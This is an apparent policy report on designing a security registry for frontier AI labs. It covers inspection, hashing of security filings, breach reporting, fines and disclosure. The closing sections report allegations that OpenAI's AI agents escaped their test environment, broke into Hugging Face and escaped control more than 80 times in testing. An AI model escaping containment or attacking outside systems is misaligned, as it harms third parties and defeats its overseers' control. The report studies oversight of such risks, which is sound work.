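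### When AI does the testing

AI systems can now find software flaws that human testers would miss or never have time to look for. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's strongest models found weaknesses when OpenAI had them attack the boundaries of its training environment. If such tests become cheap, a lab could run them every week and cover all of its software, instead of only what four people can examine in a month.

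Stronger models help attackers too. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026 because of the growing risk from models with more powerful cyber abilities. A penetration test therefore goes out of date even if the lab changes nothing. The September test shows how Osier held up against people with the tools available then, but a model released in December might find a route that they couldn't. A registrar should require a new test when a much stronger model becomes available, as well as on a fixed schedule.

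Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Security testing is also difficult because the strongest tester may be an unreleased model owned by the lab under inspection. If the registrar uses a weaker public model, it may miss what a well-equipped attacker would find. If it borrows the lab's model, it has to trust that the lab hasn't weakened it. Using a rival lab's model would avoid this problem, but few labs would want a competitor's system searching their network. The best compromise is probably for the registrar to run several labs' models on its own computers and give them only the access a human tester would have.

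More discoveries also mean more repairs. If an AI system finds 200 real faults and a lab can safely fix 20 a week, the last one will stay open for ten weeks. An inspector should look at how quickly the lab fixes serious faults rather than how many are open, because a lab that searches thoroughly will have a longer list than one that hardly searches.

### What a passed test leaves open

A passed test shows that one team found no way in during a set time. How reassuring that is depends on how good the team was. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a thief could find a route to Osier's weights, and that the testers would find such a route 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that a route exists falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%. If the testers would find it just 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. A second team helps if it works differently from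 the first, but two teams with the same training and tools may well miss the same things.

Testing today's defences can't prove that nobody stole the weights last year. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Google could trace Linwei Ding's first upload nineteen months later only because it still had the network records. If Osier deletes its logs after twelve months, an inspector can't reconstruct a theft older than that. Even if Osier kept every log, the logs couldn't rule out a theft if they didn't cover the route the thief used, or if the thief could alter them.

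An inspector can still search the existing records for unexplained copies and transfers. At most, the inspector could honestly report finding no sign of theft in certain systems between certain dates. For Osier, the inspector would also have to report that the search did not cover the old laptops or anything from before the logs begin.

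## Keeping the registry's own contents safe

The registrar would keep the security file and inspector's report for every lab, including Osier, in one place. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to steal a model would then have good reason to attack the registrar first.

### What a thief could learn from the registry

Suppose the registry holds the full security files of eight labs. A thief who copies Osier's file learns that Site B is the weak point, and that until 1 March the training snapshots are easier to steal than the master copy. The thief also gets the names of the 18 people who can copy the whole model, any of whom might be bribed or blackmailed. Spies would normally spend months gathering this information, and might get caught doing it.

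Osier already has the same information on its own computers, but a thief who breaks into Osier gets only Osier's file, while one who breaks into the registry could get all eight. If Osier protects its weights at SL4 and the registrar manages only SL2, a criminal gang that couldn't break into Osier could steal its file from the registrar and sell it to a state that might be able to. The registrar would therefore have to be about as secure as the best-protected lab on its list, which would be hard for a small public office.

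The risk that a thief could steal the registry's contents is probably the best argument against a security registry. However, the file doesn't contain the weights, so a thief who has read it still has to break in. Security engineers also try not to rely on defences that work only while attackers don't know about them. A list of unfixed faults goes out of date within months if the lab fixes them, but building layouts and staff names can stay useful to a thief for years.

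McKernon and colleagues recommend that a registry be "pragmatically confidential and secure". Two break-ins at US government agencies suggest that this is hard to achieve.

### The 2015 thefts from the US personnel office

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept the background investigations of people who had applied for sensitive government work. In 2015 it discovered that hackers had stolen personnel records on 4.2 million people and background investigation records on 21.5 million (OPM, 2015). Citing OPM's press secretary, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the thefts affected 22.1 million people in total, since 3.6 million were in both groups.

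The loss of the background investigation records was more damaging. They covered 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million other people, mostly applicants' spouses or partners. According to an OPM statement reproduced by HSDL, a digital library on homeland security, the stolen data included Social Security numbers, findings from some of the investigators' interviews, and about 1.1 million sets of fingerprints, a count OPM later raised to 5.6 million. The hackers also took the usernames and passwords applicants had used to fill in their forms.

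A Homeland Security official said the hackers had access from May 2014 to April 2015 and were active from June 2014 to January 2015, according to Federal News Network's *21.5 million people impacted by breach of OPM’s background investigation databases*. OPM found signs of the second theft only in early June 2015, while investigating another incident. When it announced the theft in July, officials revealed little about who had done it or how. OPM had no evidence that the hackers had reached payroll, health or retirement records.

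A registry that vetted lab employees would create similar files, containing details of debts, affairs and other material for blackmail. The registrar needs only the result and date of each check, so the registry shouldn't store the files themselves. The vetting agency would still have to keep them, but the registry wouldn't hold a second copy that could be stolen.

### The 2024 intrusion into the chemical security tool

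The second case is closer to an AI registry because its files described security measures. From 2007 to 2023, US chemical plants submitted their vulnerability assessments and security plans through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. An assessment could include the location of a plant's security features, and a plan could describe its fences, locks, alarms and cybersecurity controls.

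Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder broke into a device that connected the system to the outside. The intruder installed a webshell, a hidden program for running commands remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA (2024) told the plants that the intruder might have accessed their screening forms, vulnerability assessments, security plans and user accounts, as well as personal details submitted for vetting for terrorist ties.

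CISA found no evidence that the intruder got beyond the device or took data out of the system. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, all the information was encrypted, and the keys were stored where the intruder's type of access couldn't reach them. CISA notified everyone anyway, because the number of people and organisations potentially at risk made it a major incident under federal law. CISA was describing its own system, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that no theft took place. Still, the case is a decent argument for encrypting data and storing the keys elsewhere.

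The intrusion at CISA is also a reason to delete old files. The chemical programme had lapsed about six months earlier, but CISA was still storing up to sixteen years of submissions. An AI registry law should set a date for deleting each file that has been replaced, and provide for returning or destroying the rest if the law expires.

The plants received CISA's letter on 20 June, nearly five months after the intrusion. The press had been reporting on it since March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. That delay would be far too long for a lab, which might be able to fix the weaknesses described in its file before a thief used them. A registrar should warn every affected lab within hours of finding an intruder, even before it knows what the intruder saw.

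Because CISA collected little data, it had no contact details for the people the plants had submitted for vetting, so it couldn't tell them about the intrusion and had to ask the plants to do so voluntarily. This still seems better than holding millions of home addresses just to warn people of a breach, but a registrar should get each lab to agree in advance to pass on such warnings.

### Three ways to store a security file

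The simplest design keeps every lab's full entry in one central file. An official can then compare the fields in Osier's entry with each other at a desk, or look up a site at any hour if someone reports a theft. However, a single break-in could expose the entries of every lab.

Alternatively, the registrar can keep a summary and read the details only at the lab. Osier's summary might record two sites under code names, 44 copies of the weights, 18 people who can copy the whole model, two known weaknesses with deadlines for fixing them, and no outside test at one site. That is enough for an official to send an inspector to the untested site. The summary would also be some help to a thief, but it would not reveal locations or names.

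Anthropic already lets outsiders work in roughly this way. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. However, reading at the lab takes more of an official's time and lets the lab see which documents interest the inspectors. Without some safeguard, the lab could also edit the file before they arrived.

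In a third design, the lab keeps the whole file and the registrar stores only its cryptographic hash, the same kind of fingerprint users check a downloaded model with.

| Design | What a thief gets from the registrar | What an official can do without visiting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full central file | Every lab's defences and known faults | Compare all the details, within and between labs | One break-in can expose every lab |
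| Central summary | Rough numbers and dates | Decide where to send inspectors | The lab controls the details until someone reads them |
| Hash only | Strings of characters that reveal nothing about the file | Confirm that the lab filed something by the deadline | The official knows nothing else until the lab produces the file |

### How the hash design works

Suppose Osier completes a new security file in January and an inspector wants to read it in April.

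1. Osier adds a long random number to the file and saves the final version.
2. It runs the file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters.
3. Osier's accountable officer signs the hash and sends it to the registrar, who records the date and returns a signed receipt.
4. Osier stores the file and a backup. If it needs to correct something, it writes a new file with a new hash and keeps the old one.
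5. In April, Osier gives the inspector the January file. The inspector runs it through the same function on the registrar's own computer.
6. The inspector compares the result with the 64 characters recorded in January.

If they match, the inspector can be confident that this is the file Osier had in January. If Osier had changed its limit on outgoing data from 137 megabytes a day to 138, about 60 of the 64 characters would be different.

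The random number, which stays at the lab, prevents guessing. Without it, if the registrar stored a hash of the single sentence "18 people can copy the whole file", a thief could hash the same sentence with every number from 1 to 1,000 in place of 18 and see which hash matched. Osier could also hash each of the eight fields separately, with a different random number for each, and let a specialist check the access list without seeing the known weaknesses.

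A dishonest lab might prepare two files with the same hash, one accurate and one flattering, and decide later which to show. For SHA-256 this would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or some 11 trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second, unless someone finds a flaw in the function. Researchers have produced such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. The registrar should therefore be able to make labs rehash their old files with a newer function before the current one is broken.

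A matching hash is not evidence that the file's contents are true. If Osier wrote in January that Site B had a hardware limit, the match confirms only that Osier wrote it. That can still be useful after a theft, because Osier couldn't rewrite the file to claim it had reported all along that the limit was missing.

A mismatch is hard to interpret, because Osier may have falsified the file or an employee may have saved it again in a slightly different format. If Osier destroys the file, nobody can reconstruct it from 64 characters, so the law would have to require labs to keep their files and produce them on request.

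The best choice is probably a central summary combined with a hash of the full file. Officials could plan inspections from the summary, and the hash would prevent labs from secretly improving their files beforehand. For the few most dangerous models, the registrar might also keep an encrypted copy of the full file on a computer with no network connection, and give the key to a different agency. Officials could use that copy if a lab lost its own or refused to hand it over.

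### Who may see what

McKernon and colleagues want businesses that use frontier models to verify that those models are registered, so the registry needs a public lookup. It should show only whether a model is registered, and only for released models. If it confirmed the code name of an internal model, rivals and spies would learn that the model existed.

Inspectors need the full file, but only for the labs they are inspecting. In a registry with 18 inspectors, Osier's file might be open only to the five inspecting it, for the weeks of the visit. Those five are insiders at the registrar, which should therefore log every time someone reads the file and require two people to approve any copy. Outside specialists need the same restrictions, because attackers target them too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models in March. It also disclosed that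 in May attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either case, but called both incidents near-misses.

The registry can often answer another agency's question without sharing the whole file. For example, an intelligence agency that hears of a plan to attack a particular data centre needs to know whether a registered model is there and whom to call. The law should list which agencies may ask and for what purpose. A lab would write its list of weaknesses guardedly, with its lawyers' help, if it thought the list might reach officials negotiating a military contract or a regulator investigating something else.

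New York's RAISE Act exempts labs' confidential reports from the state's public records law, which lets anyone request an agency's documents. Agencies can already withhold trade secrets under that law, but they may have to defend each refusal in court. An express exemption makes refusals easier to defend, though it doesn't protect the reports from hackers. If New York's office used its rulemaking power to ask for security files, it should first make sure that the exemption covers them.

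*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed in September that New York use an existing financial-regulation platform to pass confidential safety reports to other states. Narayan argues that some of the most serious risks may come from models that labs run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public ones. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were copies of an unreleased research model. A state without its own reporting law might learn about such an incident only from the news.

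The proposal makes sense for incident reports, which other states may need to act on quickly, but it would be a poor way to share security files. Each state has its own public records law, so another state might have to release a document that New York can withhold. More copies also mean more chances of theft. If each of 50 states independently had a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

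The same caution applies to foreign governments. A country that hosts a data centre has a good claim to see the site record for that building, but not the names of staff in another country. If two governments accept the same security file, they could compare hashes of their copies to check whether the lab gave them both the same version, without exchanging the file.

### The case for publishing more

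Secrecy also shields labs and registry officials from deserved criticism. A lab with poor security would want only a few sworn officials to know about it, and a registrar who had cancelled half of the year's inspections might not want to publish that number.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a METR employee, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that companies can learn from each other's methods, scientists outside the industry can join the debate, and readers can judge how well the investigators did their job. The essay is about the risk that humans lose control of AI. That field has no settled methods of measurement, so it needs open scientific argument more than lab security does. It would be reckless to publish the evidence that Site B has no limit on outgoing data. But the need to judge the investigators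 applies fully to a registry, since a bad inspector and a good one can both write "no serious faults found".

METR's recent work at Anthropic is a good example of the trade-off, although it was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not about security. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

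Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so its concern was competition rather than theft. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR could at least reveal that the redactions mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, which a registrar with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to worry about.

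METR also saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Someone who read only the public version would have been more certain than Anthropic was that the figure was below two. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models at the time were low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

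That is a good reason for someone outside the lab, though not necessarily everyone, to read the full version. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the unredacted METR report to the House of Commons committee that oversees business and technology. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that a case for not publishing material doesn't rule out disclosing it to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

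Byrne has the better argument, since a rival lab gains nothing from a confidential reading unless someone leaks the report. If Anthropic fears a leak, committee members could read the report at its offices and leave without a copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly thinks the US Congress should see the full version. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all.

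Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

A registrar could publish much without helping a thief, including how many sites it inspected, how its inspectors work, how many planted errors they found, and how long labs took on average to fix serious faults. Results for a particular lab should wait until the lab has fixed the fault, because publishing that Osier failed its test in March could attract thieves. With only eight labs, even totals can reveal too much. If the registrar reports that seven passed, and seven have announced that they did, everyone can work out which one failed.

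The registrar, rather than the lab, should decide what to remove from a published report. Like METR, it should disclose whether the report's conclusions depend on the removed material. An auditor who answers to the legislature should be able to read everything the registrar withholds, because the registrar could otherwise use redactions to hide inspections it missed.

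## Responding to changes, breaches and false filings

If Osier confirms its registry entry in January and rents space in a third data centre a week later, it doesn't have to report the new site until July. The weights could be stored there for almost six months before officials know to inspect it. A registry therefore needs rules on what labs must report between routine confirmations, and powers to act when a report is alarming, late or false.

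### Events that should reopen an entry

Illinois will have a register much like New York's from 1 January 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers file almost the same form and renew it every year instead of every two. Neither law sets a deadline for renewing the form after a material change, and the form doesn't ask about security. A security registry would need its own list of events. One possible schedule is:

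| Event | When the lab reports it | What the registrar does next |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected theft of weights, or an intruder who could have reached them | Within 24 hours of suspecting it, with a fuller report two days later | Orders the lab to keep its logs, tells the police and intelligence agencies, and warns other labs that use the same supplier or software |
| A serious weakness | Within 72 hours | Agrees a repair date and a temporary measure, then tests the repair |
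| Tests that show a model is more capable than expected | Within a week, and before release | Raises the required security level and compares it with the level the lab has reached |
| A new site or cloud provider | 30 days before the weights arrive | Gets the provider's site record and decides whether to visit first |
| A major change to the software that protects the weights | Two weeks before the change | Decides whether earlier test results still count |

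Labs change their software every day, so the last row has to be narrow. It could cover only the programs that control who may copy weights, those that limit outgoing data and those that store encryption keys. A weakness could count as serious if it lets one employee, or an outsider with one stolen password, take a full copy of the weights. The gap in Osier's two-person rule, which doesn't yet cover training snapshots, would qualify. In an emergency, such as a fire at Site A, Osier should be able to move the weights first and report the move the same day.

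Reporting a theft within a day can still help, even though a thief can copy the whole file in 13 minutes and the report won't bring the weights back. The thief may have used a flaw in software that seven other labs also run, so a report could warn them. Officials who watch for biological attacks would also want to know that someone new has the model.

The time limit for reporting a theft should run from when a lab first suspects one, because confirming it can take months. This would produce false alarms. If eight labs each reported five suspected thefts a month, the registrar would get 480 reports a year, or about two every working day. One or two officials could handle that, but labs shouldn't suffer for reporting a false alarm.

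### Incident deadlines in four jurisdictions

The three American state laws set deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident". The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its Code of Practice gives deadlines in days.

| Law | Deadline | Must a lab report a theft of weights that has hurt nobody? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
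| New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | No | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code | Yes, if the lab has signed the Code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

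In Illinois, as in New York and California, a theft of weights counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes this gap in California's definition. The 24-hour rule does not close it, because the rule applies only to incidents that already meet the definition. If a terrorist group stole a model that could help it make a biological weapon, none of the three laws would require the lab to tell the state the next day.

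According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments to the state's bill limited some types of incident to those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Requiring harm is a reasonable way to keep trivial events out of a reporting system, but it works badly for stolen weights, because the harm may come a year later in another country, and nobody may ever connect it to the theft.

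A lab that has signed the EU's Code must report the theft even if no one has been hurt. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A lab that hasn't signed could argue that it doesn't have to report the theft, since the AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A five-day deadline is also too slow for warning other labs about a flaw that thieves are already using.

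The New York and Illinois laws have another gap. Both require every developer of a frontier model to report critical safety incidents, but only developers above the revenue threshold can be fined for not reporting them.

### From a correction plan to suspension

Most faults that inspectors find will be ordinary ones that the lab is willing to fix. For these, the registrar needs a routine that gets tougher only if the lab doesn't act. For Osier's unprotected snapshots, it might go like this:

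1. Osier agrees to a correction plan. By 1 March, two people will have to approve every copy of a snapshot. Until then, Osier keeps the snapshots on a server that only the 18 people who can already copy the whole model can reach.
2. On 2 March an inspector uses an engineer's account to try to copy a snapshot.
3. If the attempt succeeds and Osier has no good excuse, the registrar fines it, and the fine grows each week.
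4. If Osier still does nothing, the registrar limits its training. Osier may not start a run that would probably produce a model needing more protection than Osier can provide.
5. As a last resort, the registrar suspends Osier's work on the affected models until it passes an inspection.

Limiting new training is a useful sanction because it prevents the lab from making something even more valuable to steal, while customers can keep using the existing models. A lab racing its competitors would probably also fear a three-month delay more than a fine. However, the limit depends on a forecast of what the next model will be able to do, and the lab may dispute that forecast.

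Mitch and colleagues also list public disclosure of violations as a sanction in SAFE-AI. If the registrar always had to wait for a lab to fix a problem before publicizing the violation, a lab that never fixed it would avoid disclosure. The registrar could instead announce, before the problem is fixed, that Osier had missed a security deadline, without revealing which one.

The registrar would have to skip most of these steps if a theft were under way. It would need an emergency power to order a lab to disconnect a site immediately. To prevent abuse, the order could expire after a week unless a judge extended it.

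### Why suspending public access doesn't protect the weights

Suppose the registrar orders Osier to stop serving customers because Site B has no hardware limit on outgoing data. Osier's website goes down that afternoon, but the 30 working copies of the model stay on the same computers, behind the same doors, and the same accounts can still reach them. An intruder who already had access could keep copying the model.

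The order would stop rivals from using the model's answers to train their own models, and hackers from attacking through the public service. It would not protect the model from a dishonest engineer or a spy among the cloud provider's staff.

To protect the weights, the order has to deal with the copies. Osier could securely erase the 30 copies at Site B, disconnect the computers at Site A that hold the other 14, and close all but a handful of the 400 accounts. An inspector would then check the work and search for copies that Osier had missed. Customers, possibly including hospitals, would lose the service in this case too. If Osier could install the missing hardware limit within a few days, the registrar should probably let it do that instead.

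### Requiring customers to use registered models

McKernon and colleagues propose enforcing registration mainly by barring businesses from using unregistered frontier models, and secondarily by fining developers.

This would probably get labs to register, because a lab that earns $8 billion a year from business customers won't risk that income to avoid registering. The government could also find unregistered labs more easily, because thousands of purchasing departments would be asking for proof of registration.

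The customer rule does much less for security. A lab that keeps its best model for its own research has no customers for it, so nobody would ask whether it was registered. A registered model can also be badly protected. Osier registered its model while one engineer could still take a snapshot on their own, and a bank that looked the model up would have learned only that Osier had filed an entry. The rule could even do some harm if the bank mistook registration for a sign of quality.

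A government could go further and let businesses use only models whose labs had passed a security inspection. That would in effect be a licence, and the registrar might never be willing to withdraw it. If 20,000 businesses had built a model into their products, removing it from the approved list would disrupt all of them, and the lab would know that officials were reluctant to do so.

### How large a fine has to be

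The security measure in the earlier example cost $30 million a year. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a lab that skips it. A fine of *F* then costs such a lab *F*/2 on average, so skipping the measure is cheaper unless *F* is more than $60 million. More generally, if a measure costs *c* and the chance of being caught is *p*, the fine has to exceed *c*/*p*.

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which would cost the lab $500,000 on average. The $3 million maximum for later violations would cost it $1.5 million on average. Even if inspectors caught every violation, the larger fine would be a tenth of the cost of complying.

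The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is far more useful against a large company. For a lab with a turnover of $10 billion, it would be $300 million.

| Chance of being caught | Fine needed | Average cost of New York's $3 million fine | Average cost of a $300 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Over $30 million | $3 million | $300 million |
| 50% | Over $60 million | $1.5 million | $150 million |
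| 25% | Over $120 million | $750,000 | $75 million |
| 10% | Over $300 million | $300,000 | $30 million |

McKernon and colleagues also want fines set as a percentage of turnover. But securing a data centre doesn't cost less when a lab's turnover is low. A 3% fine for a lab with a turnover of $600 million would be $18 million, which is less than the measure costs. The law could avoid this by setting the maximum fine at a share of turnover or several times what the lab saved by breaking the rule, whichever is higher.

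New York could reach $60 million in penalties if it proved 21 separate violations. The first would cost the lab $1 million and the other twenty $3 million each, for a total of $61 million. The New York State Senate's text has no rule for counting violations, so a lab would dispute a count that treated every unapproved copy as a separate violation.

The calculation leaves out the lab's own interest in avoiding theft. In the earlier example, the measure saved the lab an average of $20 million a year, so its net cost was $10 million and the fine would need to exceed only $20 million. If someone outside the lab found out, bad publicity, lawsuits and lost government contracts could also cost it more than the fine. But executives may doubt that inspectors will catch them, or expect to leave before the lab is fined. A very large fine also gives a lab more reason to hide a fault.

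New York's fines are probably large enough to make a company publish a document on time, but they are too small to influence a decision about a $30 million security measure unless one of these other consequences provides most of the deterrence.

### False filings

New York's AI office can also fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in its registration, or $365,000 over a full year. If the office added security questions to the form, a lab that falsely claimed to have the $30 million measure would save about 82 times the full-year fine. The attorney general could seek a larger penalty if the lab repeated the lie in public statements about its framework.

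The department that houses the AI office already has a better system for financial companies. Its cybersecurity rule requires banks, insurers and other firms to file a statement by 15 April each year. A firm either certifies that it materially complied throughout the previous calendar year, or admits that it didn't, identifies the sections it failed to follow and gives a timetable for fixing the problems. The most senior executive and the head of information security both sign the statement, and the firm must keep the supporting evidence for five years.

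An AI registry could copy most of this. The option to admit a failure matters because an executive who can only certify or refuse to file has a reason to certify anyway. Requiring two signatures makes it harder for the chief executive to claim that nobody mentioned the problem. But the company is still vouching for itself, and examiners can find what it leaves out. In 2021 the department fined a mortgage company, Residential Mortgage Services, $1.5 million after a routine examination uncovered a 2019 break-in that the company had never reported.

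From 2028, an Illinois law will require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it follows its published framework, including the part on protecting unreleased weights. Many of the law's duties begin then, a year after it takes effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor can read the unredacted documents. The auditor and the lab may not have a financial interest in each other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. These rules restore much of what New York dropped from its first RAISE Act. However, the lab may redact the auditor's report before the state gets it, so officials may not see the details about security.

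Audits may also fail if a company sets out to deceive the auditors. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference by driving cars with portable measuring equipment on board. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

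A lab could cheat in a similar way, with an access system that requires a second approver only for requests from accounts that inspectors use. Inspectors should therefore borrow ordinary engineers' accounts and choose them at the last minute.

Volkswagen also cheated even though US law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars that regulators first identified. The company presumably didn't expect to be caught. This is only one case, but it suggests that a registrar with money to spend should hire more inspectors before asking the legislature for larger fines.

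### Labs that report their own faults

Suppose Osier discovers that it has broken a rule, and the fine is $60 million. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the violation, keeping quiet costs Osier an average of $30 million. Osier has a financial reason to confess only if confessing costs less than that, so the registrar would have to cut the fine by more than half if it confesses. If inspectors have a 10% chance, the registrar would have to cut the fine by more than 90%.

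The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered reductions of this size for decades. It can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. Without a similar condition, an AI lab could skip a security measure that costs $30 million a year, report itself after two years and keep the $60 million it saved.

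The same approach would suit an AI registry, with a deadline of 72 hours instead of 21 days for a serious weakness. The registrar should reduce the penalty for the weakness but not for a deliberate lie about it. For example, if Osier reports that Site B has no limit on outgoing data, it should get the reduction. But if its chief executive certified in January that the limit existed, knowing it did not, the registrar should still punish the false certificate.

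### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has no registrar who could have sent inspectors to OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November.

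The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state claims that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. These allegations are unproven. New York and Illinois will let members of the public report incidents, so a company in Hugging Face's position could tell those states directly.

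The complaint's first page cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 would have been awkward to apply, because it generally treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company may not have had to report most of those incidents under SB 53.

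Part of California's case against OpenAI resembles a case about a false filing, because it alleges that the company misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies. But OpenAI chose the wording of those promises, so a court will have to decide what a reader would have understood by them. Specific claims in a signed security file, such as how many seconds it takes to halt a job, would be much easier to prove false.

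The state has also struggled to get documents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A registrar would already have had a security file and could have sent an inspector to read the logs. A lab that resists a subpoena might also resist an inspector, so a registry law should make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, with a fine that grows daily.

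A court can do more than New York's AI office can. California is asking for civil penalties and an injunction that could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total will depend on how the court counts violations. But the state filed its suit about four months after the attack, and the case could take years. If California wins, a judge will have to decide what counts as adequate containment for AI agents without an agreed standard to rely on, and the order will bind only OpenAI.
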